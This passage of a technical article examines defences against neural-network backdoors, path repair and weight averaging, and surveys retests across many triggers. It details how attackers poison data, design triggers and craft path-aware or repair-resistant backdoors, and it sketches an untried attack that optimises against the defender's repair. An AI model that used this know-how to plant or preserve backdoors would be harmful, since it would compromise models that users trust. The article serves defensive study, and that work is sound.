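# When repairing backdoored neural networks by combining weights fails

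## What path repair and weight averaging assume

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, which may be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or some transformation of either. On every other input the network behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are a risk for anyone who uses a network that someone else trained. Because training a large network from scratch is expensive, many users download a pretrained model from a public repository and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small amount of their own data.

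Two defences try to remove a backdoor by changing a network's weights. Path repair, also called mode connectivity repair (MCR), trains a curve between the weights of two models and keeps a model from a point along it. Weight averaging replaces several models with one whose weights are the mean of theirs. Both are appealing because the defender doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of the trigger, but they depend on conditions that the defender often cannot check.

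Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, use a standard method. They paste a small white block into the bottom right corner of a random 10% of the training images, change those images' labels to the class the attacker wants, and train as usual. The network learns the real task from the untouched images, and learns from the altered ones to predict the attacker's class when the white block is present. Other triggers can be much harder to spot. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, list real-world objects, invisible patterns, and attacks that leave every label correct, so inspecting the data reveals no mislabelled images. For text, Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, use inserted rare words,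 a fixed sentence, synonym swaps, and paraphrases into a particular sentence structure.

An attacker who controls the training can alter the training procedure, or skip poisoned data and edit the weights of a finished, harmless model until it responds to the trigger. He can therefore choose where in weight space the model ends up, whereas an attacker who only poisons data leaves that to ordinary training.

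Researchers describe a backdoored model by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that get the output the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a film-review classifier to answer "negative", researchers measure ASR by adding the trigger to test reviews whose true label is positive and counting the share classified as negative. Even a benign model will have an ASR above zero, because it misclassifies some positive reviews anyway and a trigger that rewrites the sentence may blur its meaning. Arora and colleagues therefore treat a benign model's ASR as an approximate floor. Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful when ASR falls below 15%, which is their own cut-off. Zhao and colleagues mostly plot the attack failure rate, 100% minus ASR, so higher curves on their graphs mean a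 better defence. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, which experimenters have but a real defender does not.

### The two procedures

Path repair borrows its machinery from work that had nothing to do with backdoors. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, were studying the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down, as a function of the weights. They wanted a route between two separately trained networks of the same architecture along which the loss stays low. A straight line generally fails, so they used a curve, in its simplest smooth form a quadratic Bézier curve:

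$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The endpoints $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two trained models, each written as one long list of weights. A third list of the same length, $\theta$, bends the curve away from the straight line between them. Every value of $t$ gives a complete network. At $t=0$ it is $w_1$, at $t=1$ it is $w_2$, and at $t=\tfrac12$ it is one quarter $w_1$, one half $\theta$ and one quarter $w_2$.

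Zhao and colleagues turned this into a repair method for a user who has two possibly tampered models and a limited amount of clean data, meaning examples the user trusts.

1. Fix $w_1$ and $w_2$. A user with only one model fine-tunes a copy of it on the clean data and uses the copy as the other endpoint.
2. Start $\theta$ at the midpoint, $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)$.
3. Draw a random $t$ between 0 and 1, build the network $\phi_\theta(t)$, and compute its loss on a batch of clean data.
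4. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, leaving the endpoints alone.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the training budget runs out or the loss stops falling.
6. Choose a value of $t$ and keep that network as the repaired point. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output by stored averages, recompute those averages with one more pass over the data, because none exist yet for this new network.

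Steps 3 to 5 minimise the average clean loss over the curve, $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\,[\ell(\phi_\theta(t))]$, where $U(0,1)$ means that every $t$ is equally likely. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta$ is $2t(1-t)$ times the gradient at the sampled network, so draws near the middle of the curve move $\theta$ most and draws near either end barely move it. With the starting value from step 2, the curve is the straight line $(1-t)w_1 + t\,w_2$, which training then bends.

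Averaging is shorter to describe. Arora and colleagues take a backdoored model with weights $W_p$, collect $n-1$ partner models from elsewhere, such as public model hubs, and compute

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\right)$$

number by number through the whole network. No training follows and the merge consumes no data; the hope is that the other models dilute a backdoor that only one of them carries. For $n=2$ the result is $\tfrac12(W_p+W_1)$, which is exactly the point $t=\tfrac12$ on the Bézier curve before step 3 has run for the first time. So averaging two models amounts to path repair with the training left out, and the clean data's whole job in path repair is to bend the line.

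Neither procedure uses any information about the trigger. The loss in step 3 is computed only on clean inputs, and weight averaging uses no inputs. If the backdoor disappears, it does so as a side effect, because the defender has preserved the clean behaviour and done nothing to preserve the backdoor. Most failures of these repairs happen because something else preserves it.

### Basins and the order of neurons

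A basin is a region of weight space in which straight lines between models keep the loss low. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, measure departures from this with the loss barrier. For two models of roughly equal loss, it is the highest loss on the straight line between them minus the average of their own losses:

$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)w_1 + \lambda w_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(w_1) + \mathcal{L}(w_2)\big)$$

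If the loss barrier between two models is near zero, they are in the same basin, and their average should work about as well as either. Networks trained separately from different random starting weights usually have a high barrier between them. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model (the base model) usually do not, according to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss, so two backdoored models can share a basin for clean inputs, for triggered inputs scored against the attacker's target, or for both. A defender wants them to share only the clean basin.

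Separately trained networks land in different basins partly because the neurons within a layer have no natural order, so networks that compute the same function can have different weights. Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, and the output is the sum of the two. With incoming weights $(1, -1)$, the network computes $|x|$, with one neuron handling positive inputs and the other negative ones. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to $(-1, 1)$, but the network still computes $|x|$. Averaging the two versions gives incoming weights $(0, 0)$ and an output of zero for every $x$, solely because their neurons are in a different order.

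This freedom to reorder is called permutation symmetry. If a layer has weights $W_\ell$ and offsets $b_\ell$, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders its neurons, then replacing them with $PW_\ell$ and $Pb_\ell$, and the next layer's weights with $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons. They look for the reordering of one model that best matches another before combining the two. Building on an earlier conjecture, they argue that most networks found by ordinary training fall into nearly one basin once their neurons are aligned. They also construct weight settings that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line, though ordinary training does not reach settings of this kind. An attacker who controls training need not train in the ordinary way, so a defender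 can conclude little from the conjecture about a model from a hostile source.

### What has to hold for a repair to work

Combining two models' weights makes sense only if corresponding weights play corresponding roles, which requires the same architecture. Arora and colleagues add that the models must do the same job, so a sentiment classifier can be combined only with other sentiment classifiers. Yang and colleagues warn that even then, plain averaging can perform unacceptably when the models are in different loss basins. Path repair handles this case better because a curve can go around the loss barrier between them, but the defender has to find that curve with only a small set of clean examples.

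Averaging requires that the partner models not carry the same backdoor. Arora and colleagues allow compromised partners if they are "backdoored by other patterns", but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot confirm this. This condition is also hard to meet together with the previous one, because the easiest partners to merge are those fine-tuned from the same base model, and they may have inherited the same backdoor from it.

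Path repair, as Zhao and colleagues set it up, needs endpoints that implement the backdoor differently in their weights, but the backdoor itself can be the same. Their main experiment joins two models trained on the same poisoned dataset, with one trigger and one target. If the endpoints implement the backdoor in nearly the same way, the straight line between them has low loss on both clean and triggered inputs, and $\theta$ starts on that line with the backdoor intact. Clean training does little to move it away, because the clean loss is already low. If the endpoints lie in different basins, the midpoint starts out performing badly on both clean and triggered inputs. Clean training then restores the clean behaviour, but nothing restores the response to the trigger. Peng and colleagues make essentially this argument, which suggests that the one-model version of path repair is the risky case,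 because a lightly fine-tuned copy may hardly have moved from the original.

A theorem supports this claim. Under smoothness conditions, and with weights of matching size, an upper bound on the loss along the curve increases as the endpoints' internal activations grow further apart. The same holds for clean inputs, so pushing the activations apart also weakens the guarantee on accuracy. A higher upper bound does not guarantee a higher loss.

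For path repair, Zhao and colleagues assume that the clean examples are private to the user and that the attacker cannot tamper with them. If poisoned examples got in, step 3 would train $\theta$ to keep the backdoor. Averaging avoids this risk, although a careful user would still want trusted examples to check that the merged model works.

Both methods also assume that the attacker did not plan for them. Path repair and its loss function are published, so an attacker can run the repair on a model before releasing it. An attacker who supplies both endpoints has a particular advantage, because he can design them together with the path between them in mind. To defeat averaging, an attacker could make a backdoor strong enough to survive division by $n$, or release several of the other models in the average himself.

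A good repaired point must also exist, and the defender has to find it. Networks very close to a backdoored endpoint behave like that endpoint, including in their response to the trigger, so the repaired point must be some distance away, but moving further may reduce clean accuracy. A defender can measure clean accuracy along the whole curve with held-out examples, but cannot measure ASR without the trigger and so cannot use it to choose a point. Zhao and colleagues report results at "a selected index t", which was 0.1 for one combination of dataset and architecture and 0.7 for another. Peng and colleagues fix $t$ in advance for their own variant of path repair, at 0.4 for ordinary supervised training and 0.25 when the network learns without labels. This better matches the defender's situation, but the values come from experiments on known attacks, and using them elsewhere assumes that an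 unknown backdoor fades at about the same place along the curve.

Finally, the repair has to last. ASR is measured when the procedure ends, but users usually go on to fine-tune the model for a new task or merge it again. A low ASR means that the trigger no longer changes the output. It does not measure how far the weights are from ones where it would, or how little further training would bring the backdoor back.

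## The 2020 test of an attacker who poisoned the whole path

Zhao and colleagues presented path repair at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, when few people worked on backdoor defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, counted the papers on such defences at nine leading AI and security conferences and found 3 for 2020 and 48 for 2024. Only about 58% of the defences in their survey come with a test against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows which defence to expect. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test. Their attacker knew about path repair and poisoned an entire path between two models, but path repair still worked. How reassuring this result is depends partly on how easily path repair removed the same backdoor when the attacker made no special preparations.

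### Two models with the same backdoor

The ordinary experiments used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), and two standard image network designs, a 16-layer VGG and a 26-layer ResNet. For each of the four combinations, Zhao and colleagues trained two networks on the same training set, poisoned with the white-block trigger and with "class 1" as the target. They took the defender's clean data, at most 2,500 images, from the original test set and measured the results on 5,000 other test images.

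On CIFAR-10 with VGG, the two backdoored networks misclassified 15% and 13% of clean images, against 12% for an untampered network. The attack succeeded on 99.93% of triggered images for one backdoored network and 98% for the other. Zhao and colleagues then trained the path between them for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images. The network at $t=0.1$ on the path misclassified 12% of clean images, and the attack succeeded on 1.1% of triggered images.

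That point is still close to the first endpoint. Putting $t=0.1$ into the Bézier formula gives 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$, so a network made mostly of backdoored weights had lost its backdoor. Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images, scored against their true labels, followed much the same curve as the ordinary test error. So besides no longer answering "class 1", these networks mostly classified images as if the white block weren't there.

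Path repair also worked when one model's training set was 30% poisoned and the other's 10%, and on CIFAR-100, a version of the image task with 100 classes. It also worked against a harder attack in which the trigger shifts each image to the next class instead of sending every image to class 1. Zhao and colleagues reported success with a single model and its fine-tuned copy, but that variant did much worse in later retests.

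Among the alternatives, fine-tuning one backdoored model on the same 2,500 clean images came closest to path repair, with 84% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.5% on CIFAR-10 with VGG. In pruning, the defender deletes the filters (small pattern detectors) that contribute least to the output, about 60% of the VGG's parameters, and retrains the rest. This gave 88% clean accuracy, the same as path repair, but left the ASR at 43%.

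The gap between path repair and fine-tuning varied widely with the dataset and network. On SVHN with ResNet, both reached 96% clean accuracy, but fine-tuning left an ASR of 14% and path repair left 2.5%. With 250 clean images, the gap grew, and the ASRs were 63% and 4.3%. There was no such gap on CIFAR-10 with VGG, where fine-tuning kept ASR between 0.5% and 2.8% whatever the amount of clean data, so fine-tuning alone was enough to remove the backdoor.

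Fine-tuning does have a practical weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that its results depended on the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes in the weights. A high rate removed the backdoor quickly but reduced accuracy. A low rate preserved accuracy but, with 1,000 clean images, left ASR at about 40%. A defender who cannot measure ASR cannot tell which of these has happened. Path repair was steadier on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the one combination where they repeated it. Over ten runs with different starting points and learning rates, and with 2,500 clean images, ASR and clean accuracy each had a standard deviation below half a percentage point.

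### Noisy weights and input gradients

Zhao and colleagues offered two analyses to explain why the path works. In one, they compared the path with random movement by adding noise to the weights of a backdoored endpoint, scaling the noise at each weight to the difference between the two endpoints. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, the noisy copies of the first endpoint averaged 21% clean accuracy and 97% ASR, and a larger sample of 1,000 noisy copies also combined poor accuracy with a working backdoor. They concluded that nobody is likely to find a good repaired model by chance.

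That conclusion seems right, but random noise is a weak comparison. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in a direction that the clean data determine, and it removed the backdoor from this same network. The experiment therefore supports using clean data more than it supports using a path. The 97% is also ambiguous, because a network so damaged that it misclassifies four in five clean images may classify many inputs as class 1 whether or not they contain the trigger.

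The other analysis uses input gradients. The input gradient of an image is the direction in which small changes to its pixels would raise the network's loss fastest. If two networks have the same loss on an image and similar input gradients there, they should respond alike to nearby images. Zhao and colleagues took the cosine similarity $s$ between the gradient of a network on the path and that of an endpoint, and converted it to a distance

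$$m = \frac{|s-1|}{2}$$

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Distances were consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones, so the networks on the path resembled the endpoints more closely on clean inputs.

The argument assumes that the loss on each image stays roughly constant along the path. This is reasonable for clean images, because the defender trained the path to keep their loss steady, but it is false for triggered images whenever the repair works, since the predicted class changes from "class 1" to something else. The gradients show that networks along the path respond to triggered images differently than the endpoint networks do, but they don't explain why clean training produces that difference. The better explanation is still that nothing in clean training restores the response to the trigger.

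### The attacker trains a path first

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defender's loss function but has no access to the clean images. Zhao and colleagues tested it in five steps on CIFAR-10 with VGG, using the same kind of poisoning as before.

1. The attacker trains two backdoored networks separately on one poisoned dataset.
2. He joins them with a curve and trains it on the same poisoned data. He updates the endpoints $w_1$ and $w_2$ as well as $\theta$, so all three adjust to one another.
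3. He checks the path. On 10,000 test images, the attack failed less than 5% of the time at every point along it.
4. He releases the two endpoints and keeps $\theta$.
5. The defender takes the endpoints and trains a new $\theta$ on clean images.

The repair still worked, but over less of the path. In the ordinary experiment, most networks from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.9$ resisted the trigger. After the adaptive attack, the range was about 0.25 to 0.75. At $t=0.27$, with 2,500 clean images, the repaired network had 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.8%. The table compares this with the ordinary attack on the same dataset and architecture, using the same amount of clean data.

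| Method | Ordinary attack: clean accuracy | Ordinary attack: ASR | Path-aware attack: clean accuracy | Path-aware attack: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair ($t=0.1$ and $t=0.27$) | 88% | 1.1% | 90% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% | 88% | 4.1% |
| Pruning, then retraining | 88% | 43% | 87% | 29% |
| Training from scratch | 50% | 0.4% | 58% | 0.6% |
| Random noise on the first endpoint | 21% | 97% | 38% | 91% |

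The attack did force the defender to move much further from the first endpoint. By the Bézier formula, the network at $t=0.27$ is 53% $w_1$, 39% $\theta$ and 7% $w_2$, whereas a network that was 81% $w_1$ had been far enough away before. Training the endpoints together with a poisoned curve seems to have widened the backdoored region around each of them. A defender who used $t=0.1$ because it had worked in the ordinary experiments would have kept a network outside the repaired range, and $t=0.27$ is only just inside it.

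Zhao and colleagues also tested another kind of tampering, in which the attacker edits the weights so that the network misclassifies four chosen images. The attacker edited $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\theta$ together, and at least three of the four errors persisted along the attacker's path. The errors largely disappeared once the defender trained a new curve.

### How hard a test it was

Fine-tuning did almost as well as path repair against the path-aware attack. Its ASR was 4.1%, compared with 3.8% for path repair, and with 250 clean images fine-tuning's ASR was lower, at 3.9% compared with 4.2%. Path repair kept between one and six points more clean accuracy at every data size. Small differences deserve some caution, because something besides the attack must have differed between the two experiments. Training from scratch uses none of the attacker's weights, so it should score the same under both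 attacks, but it reached 50% in one experiment and 58% in the other.

The attacker had prepared for path repair in particular, but retraining without a path removed the backdoor just as thoroughly. The most likely explanation is that a white block in the corner is easy to train away from this network, as fine-tuning had already shown in the ordinary experiment. The adaptive attack would have been more informative on SVHN with ResNet, where path repair had succeeded and fine-tuning had failed.

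There is also a gap in the attack's design. The attacker poisoned one particular curve, and the defender never used it. Write $\ell_{\text{p}}$ for the loss on poisoned data, which rewards correct answers on clean images and "class 1" on triggered ones, and $\ell_{\text{c}}$ for the loss on clean data. The attacker solved

$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2,\,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell_{\text{p}}(\phi_\theta(t))\big]$$

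but the defender threw away his $\theta$ and found another, $\theta_{\text{c}}(w_1,w_2)$, by minimising $\ell_{\text{c}}$ with the endpoints fixed. What the attacker really wants is a pair of endpoints whose clean-trained curve is still backdoored:

$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell_{\text{p}}(\phi_{\theta_{\text{c}}(w_1,w_2)}(t))\big]$$

Zhao and colleagues did not try this attacker. He would have to rerun the defender's training, or a shortened version of it, each time he adjusted the endpoints. That would take a lot of computation but is feasible for networks this small, since the defender's 100 passes over 2,500 images amount to five passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

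Keeping the clean data private does not stop the attacker, because he can rehearse the repair with other images of the same kind, and anyone able to train the original model has plenty of those. Ben Dickson overlooked this possibility in The Next Web's *Scientists found a way to plug adversarial backdoors in deep learning models* (2020) when he wrote that an attacker without the clean examples could not implant a successful backdoor. The experiment showed only that one attacker, using one method, failed to do so.

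A simpler attack would be to release two nearly identical models as the endpoints, which is the risky case for path repair. Zhao and colleagues foresaw this and proposed treating the pair as a single model, but that relies on the one-model variant of the repair, which Peng and colleagues found unreliable. Peng and colleagues later reused the method of training the curve and its endpoints together, but against their own defence, which first reorders the neurons of one endpoint.

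Abad and colleagues object to defences that need clean examples from the original training set and suggest using other samples from the same distribution, as Zhao and colleagues did in the 2020 test. But they also find that over 73% of defences are tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, mostly with visible patches as triggers, and this is also true of the path-aware test. They add that testing an adaptive attack does not by itself show that a defence works. When they re-ran a selection of published defences, which did not include path repair, on ImageNet-1K (over a million images in 1,000 classes), all but one either left the backdoor in place or destroyed the network's accuracy.

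*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) includes a harder test than the 2020 one, though its method detects backdoors from the weights instead of removing them. The paper tests the method against increasingly sophisticated attackers, and the last one, which optimises directly against the defender's formula, defeats it. The 2020 attacker used the defender's loss function but did not optimise against the outcome of the defender's repair.

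The attacker also left the trigger unchanged. He used a fixed white block with a single target class, although the ordinary experiments had included an all-targets attack. Within months, Nguyen and Tran tested path repair on CIFAR-10 against a trigger that varies from image to image, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). The backdoor survived along the path, and their attacker did not need to know the defender's curve.

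## Path repair retested on other triggers and with one model

Nearly all of the 2020 experiments joined two separately trained models, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has only one. Zhao and colleagues tested this case in an appendix. They fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored CIFAR-10 VGG network on 2,000 clean images for 100 passes, then trained a path from the original to the copy. Even when they trained the path on only 250 clean images, the trigger had stopped working by $t=0.25$.

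Fine-tuning had already stopped the copy at the other end of the path from responding to the trigger. That copy was also more accurate on clean images than the network at $t=0.25$, so a defender could have kept it and skipped the path. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether path repair helps when fine-tuning fails, which is when a defender would need it. SVHN with ResNet would have been a better test, because fine-tuning had left an ASR of up to 63% there.

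The same gap affects the fallback of treating two nearly identical models as one. An attacker could exploit it by releasing two nearly identical copies of a model whose backdoor survives fine-tuning.

### Six triggers on a small network

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared path repair with their own defence, in which a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network guides the original's further training. They used a small 16-layer WideResNet and gave every defence 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Their defender receives one backdoored model from an untrusted party, so the path's second endpoint presumably came from that model too. For path repair, they kept the network at $t=0.3$ on the path.

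| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after path repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 17% | 4.7% |
| Trojan | 100% | 72% | 41% |
| Blend (pattern mixed into the whole image) | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Clean-label (patch plus adversarial noise, correct labels) | 99% | 75% | 33% |
| SIG (sinusoidal stripes, correct labels) | 100% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Refool (reflections) | 95% | 14% | 8.8% |

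Path repair did better than fine-tuning on five of the six triggers, but three backdoors still worked about a third of the time or more. Its average attack success rate was 26%, compared with 7% for the defence Li and colleagues proposed. Clean accuracy fell from 84% to about 80% with both.

Li and colleagues suggest that triggers containing complicated noise make the path harder to train. This fits the three failures in the table, but the mechanism is unclear because the defender trains the path only on clean images, which don't contain the trigger's noise. If a trigger's complexity matters, it must be because of how the network stores the backdoor in its weights. Later results also show that a backdoor triggered by a plain white square can survive path repair.

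The amount of clean data made a large difference. With 20% of the training set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10), path repair removed all six backdoors almost completely. But a defender with that much trusted data has other options, including fine-tuning for longer.

### Twelve triggers and three datasets

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger retest in 2025. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had less reason than Zhao and colleagues to tune path repair carefully. They used 5% of the clean training data, trained each curve for 200 passes, and kept the network at $t=0.4$. They specify the endpoints for only one illustrated example, where the curve joins a backdoored model to a "slightly fine-tuned" copy of it. The other results most likely use the same kind of pair, because their defender always starts with a single model.

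This version of the repair is weaker than the one in the 2020 appendix, where the copy had been fine-tuned for 100 passes and had already lost its backdoor.

Peng and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, using three poisoning rates for each attack. One of the 36 resulting models had an ASR of only 13% before repair. Path repair brought the ASR below their 15% cut-off in only five of the other 35. One of the five was the model with the white-square trigger, which they call BadNet, and 5% of the training images poisoned. Its ASR fell from 89% to 7.62%. At the same poisoning rate, the ASR after repair was still 99.01% for Blended, which blends a faint cartoon image over the whole picture, and 92.06% for SSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image.

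The white square was also harder to remove when the attacker had poisoned fewer images. Its ASR after path repair was 2% at a 10% poisoning rate and 18% at a 1% rate.

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of a large photograph collection, path repair almost always failed with a 50-layer ResNet. It brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 15% in only one of 21 models with a working backdoor, and that model's ASR was still 14.3%. The white square's ASR stayed above 99%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, path repair again worked against the white square, lowering its ASR to about 4%, but left Blended and SSBA above 90%.

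The outcome also depended on the network. The table gives the ASR after path repair for three network designs on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The last column gives the result of a simple alternative on the ResNet, which is to delete 1% of the network and then fine-tune for 100 passes.

| Trigger | Path repair, ResNet-18 | Path repair, VGG-19 | Path repair, Inception-v3 | Light pruning and fine-tuning, ResNet-18 |
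|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (white square) | 7.6% | 55.2% | 70.2% | 1.2% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| SSBA | 92.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% | 16.3% |
| LF (pattern designed in the frequency domain) | 97.3% | 1.0% | 22.2% | 59.1% |
| Input-aware (varies by image) | 95.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 35.2% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 20.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| LC (corner patches, correct labels) | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% | 73.0% |
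| SIG (sinusoidal stripes, correct labels) | 95.8% | 99.9% | 92.0% | 43.0% |

Nguyen and Tran defeated path repair with the input-aware trigger in 2020. The trigger survived path repair again on the ResNet, but path repair removed it from the other two networks. Path repair removed the white square from the ResNet but not from the other two. A defender therefore can't infer from one successful repair that the method will work on another network, even against the same trigger.

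Clean accuracy can stay high even when path repair fails. On the ResNet with SSBA, it fell only from 93.3% to 92.9% although the repair had failed. On ImageNet100, path repair usually raised clean accuracy slightly, but the backdoor still worked. In one case, with LC at a 1% poisoning rate, path repair strengthened the backdoor, raising the ASR from 33% to 77%, while clean accuracy rose by more than a percentage point.

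Zhao and colleagues had suggested choosing the point on the path where clean accuracy is about six percentage points below the endpoint's. With this rule, the defender might at least have noticed that the network at $t=0.4$ was still too similar to the original. But on a path between a model and its near-copy, clean accuracy may never fall that far.

### Encoders trained without labels

Path repair needs only a loss function and some clean examples, so it also applies to networks that learn without labels. Peng and colleagues tested it on image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. The attack, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to produce the features of the attacker's target class for any picture containing a white square. To measure the damage, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features for a new task.

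At $t=0.25$, path repair gave mixed results on the encoders trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same picture. It cut the ASR from about 99% to 8% or less when the new task was STL10 (everyday objects) or traffic signs. On house numbers, the ASR was still 66% for the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and 34% for the one trained on ImageNet. The attacker had prepared a separate backdoored encoder for each task, so the difference may not be due to the task.

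Path repair lowered the ASR in all eight tests against CTRL, a second attack on SimCLR encoders that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. The ASR fell below 15% in only two tests, both on STL10, where the attack was weak even before repair.

Path repair failed on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. Peng and colleagues planted a backdoor in its image encoder and gave the defender all of MS-COCO, about 120,000 captioned photographs. After repair, the ASR was still above 96% on every task, both with an added classifier and when CLIP matched pictures directly to class names.

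The dataset's size is misleading because the defender made only two passes over it in batches of 32,768. That is a few dozen updates at most, which could hardly have moved the path.

### Why a nearby endpoint leaves the backdoor in place

Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to endpoints that lie in the same loss basin, using the ResNet attacked with SSBA as an example. They plotted the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's target label, around a backdoored model and its slightly fine-tuned copy. The loss stayed low along the whole trained curve between the two.

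The curve's formula shows why this is likely. Let $\delta = w_2 - w_1$ be the change that fine-tuning made to the copy, and let $d$ be the distance that training moves $\theta$ from its starting point midway between the endpoints. The quadratic curve then becomes

$$\phi(t) = w_1 + t\,\delta + 2t(1-t)\,d$$

At $t=0.4$ the repaired point is $w_1 + 0.4\,\delta + 0.48\,d$. It includes only 40% of the fine-tuning change $\delta$, so if the full change was too small to remove the backdoor, this part probably is too. The rest of the repair depends on $d$, which starts at zero.

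Training also moves $d$ slowly. The factor $2s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the randomly drawn position on the curve, scales each update to $\theta$ and averages one third. The repaired network, at $t=0.4$, moves 48% as far as $\theta$. If the gradient is about the same all along a short path, each step on average moves the repaired network about 16% as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

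One-model path repair is therefore close to a slowed-down version of fine-tuning, and it should remove fewer backdoors for a comparable amount of training. Peng and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, where light pruning and fine-tuning left a lower ASR than path repair on all twelve attacks, although path repair had twice as many passes and began with twice the learning rate. Li and colleagues found the reverse on five of their six triggers, so which method works better must also depend on the training settings and perhaps on the network.

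Being in the same basin is not enough to explain every result, because path repair removed the white square from the same ResNet that kept SSBA. The outcome seems to depend on how far the backdoor's region extends compared with how far the defender's training moves the weights. The SBL attack can use the same white square but trains the backdoor to withstand later fine-tuning. With 5% poisoning, the ASR after path repair was 7.6% for the ordinary white square and 91.8% for the SBL version. Since the trigger was the same, the difference came from how the attacker had trained the network.

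Results on two clean-label attacks, LC and SIG, suggest that path repair removes backdoors better when its training also has to teach the network something new. Both attacks poison only images from the target class, aeroplane, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, every aeroplane in the network's training data therefore had a trigger, and its clean accuracy was only about 84%. Path repair had to teach it the missing class, which raised accuracy to 90%, and the ASR fell to 13% for LC and 1.3% for SIG. At a 5% rate, the network had already trained on ordinary aeroplanes, and both backdoors kept an ASR above 95%.

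But even a large change in the weights doesn't guarantee success. On ImageNet100, the SBL attack had cut the network's clean accuracy to about 72%. Path repair raised it to 83%, but the white square still worked on 89% of triggered images.

If the diagnosis is right, moving the endpoints apart should help. The closest comparison uses the white square trigger on VGG networks for CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images in both cases. Zhao and colleagues joined two separately trained models and got an ASR of 1.1%, while Peng and colleagues got 55%, apparently with a model and its copy. But the two experiments also differed in poisoning rate, VGG version and point on the path. The CLIP results are better evidence. Peng and colleagues reordered the neurons of one endpoint to move it into another basin and got an ASR of at most 5.3%. They used two passes per curve, as before, but their method trains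 several curves.

Separately trained endpoints might still fail against the harder triggers. Zhao and colleagues joined such models only for the white block, and Peng and colleagues seem to have tested the harder triggers only with a copy, so their results don't show whether this happens. The argument that clean training doesn't restore the response to the trigger is less convincing for attacks such as Narcissus, which optimises its trigger on a substitute model and leaves every label correct. Such attacks can tie the backdoor to features that the network also uses for clean images. Clean training would then rebuild those features in the middle of the path and could restore the backdoor too, however far apart the endpoints were.

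## When neurons or architectures do not line up

One-model path repair tends to fail because its two endpoints are nearly the same network, whereas averaging often fails because the networks are too different. Two separately trained networks can each do a task well, yet averaging their weights can produce a network that does no better than guessing. A defender can sometimes fix this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, but not when the networks have different shapes. One defence deliberately creates the mismatch to destroy the backdoor.

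### Two good networks with a useless average

Averaging the small $|x|$ network with a reordered copy of itself gave an output of zero. A simple classifier shows how the damage builds up before the output reaches zero. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons classifies which of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is larger. A positive output means that $x_1$ is larger.

| Network | Neuron 1 computes | Neuron 2 computes | Output weights | Output for (4, 1) | Output for (1, 3) |
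|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 1, −1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | −1, 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

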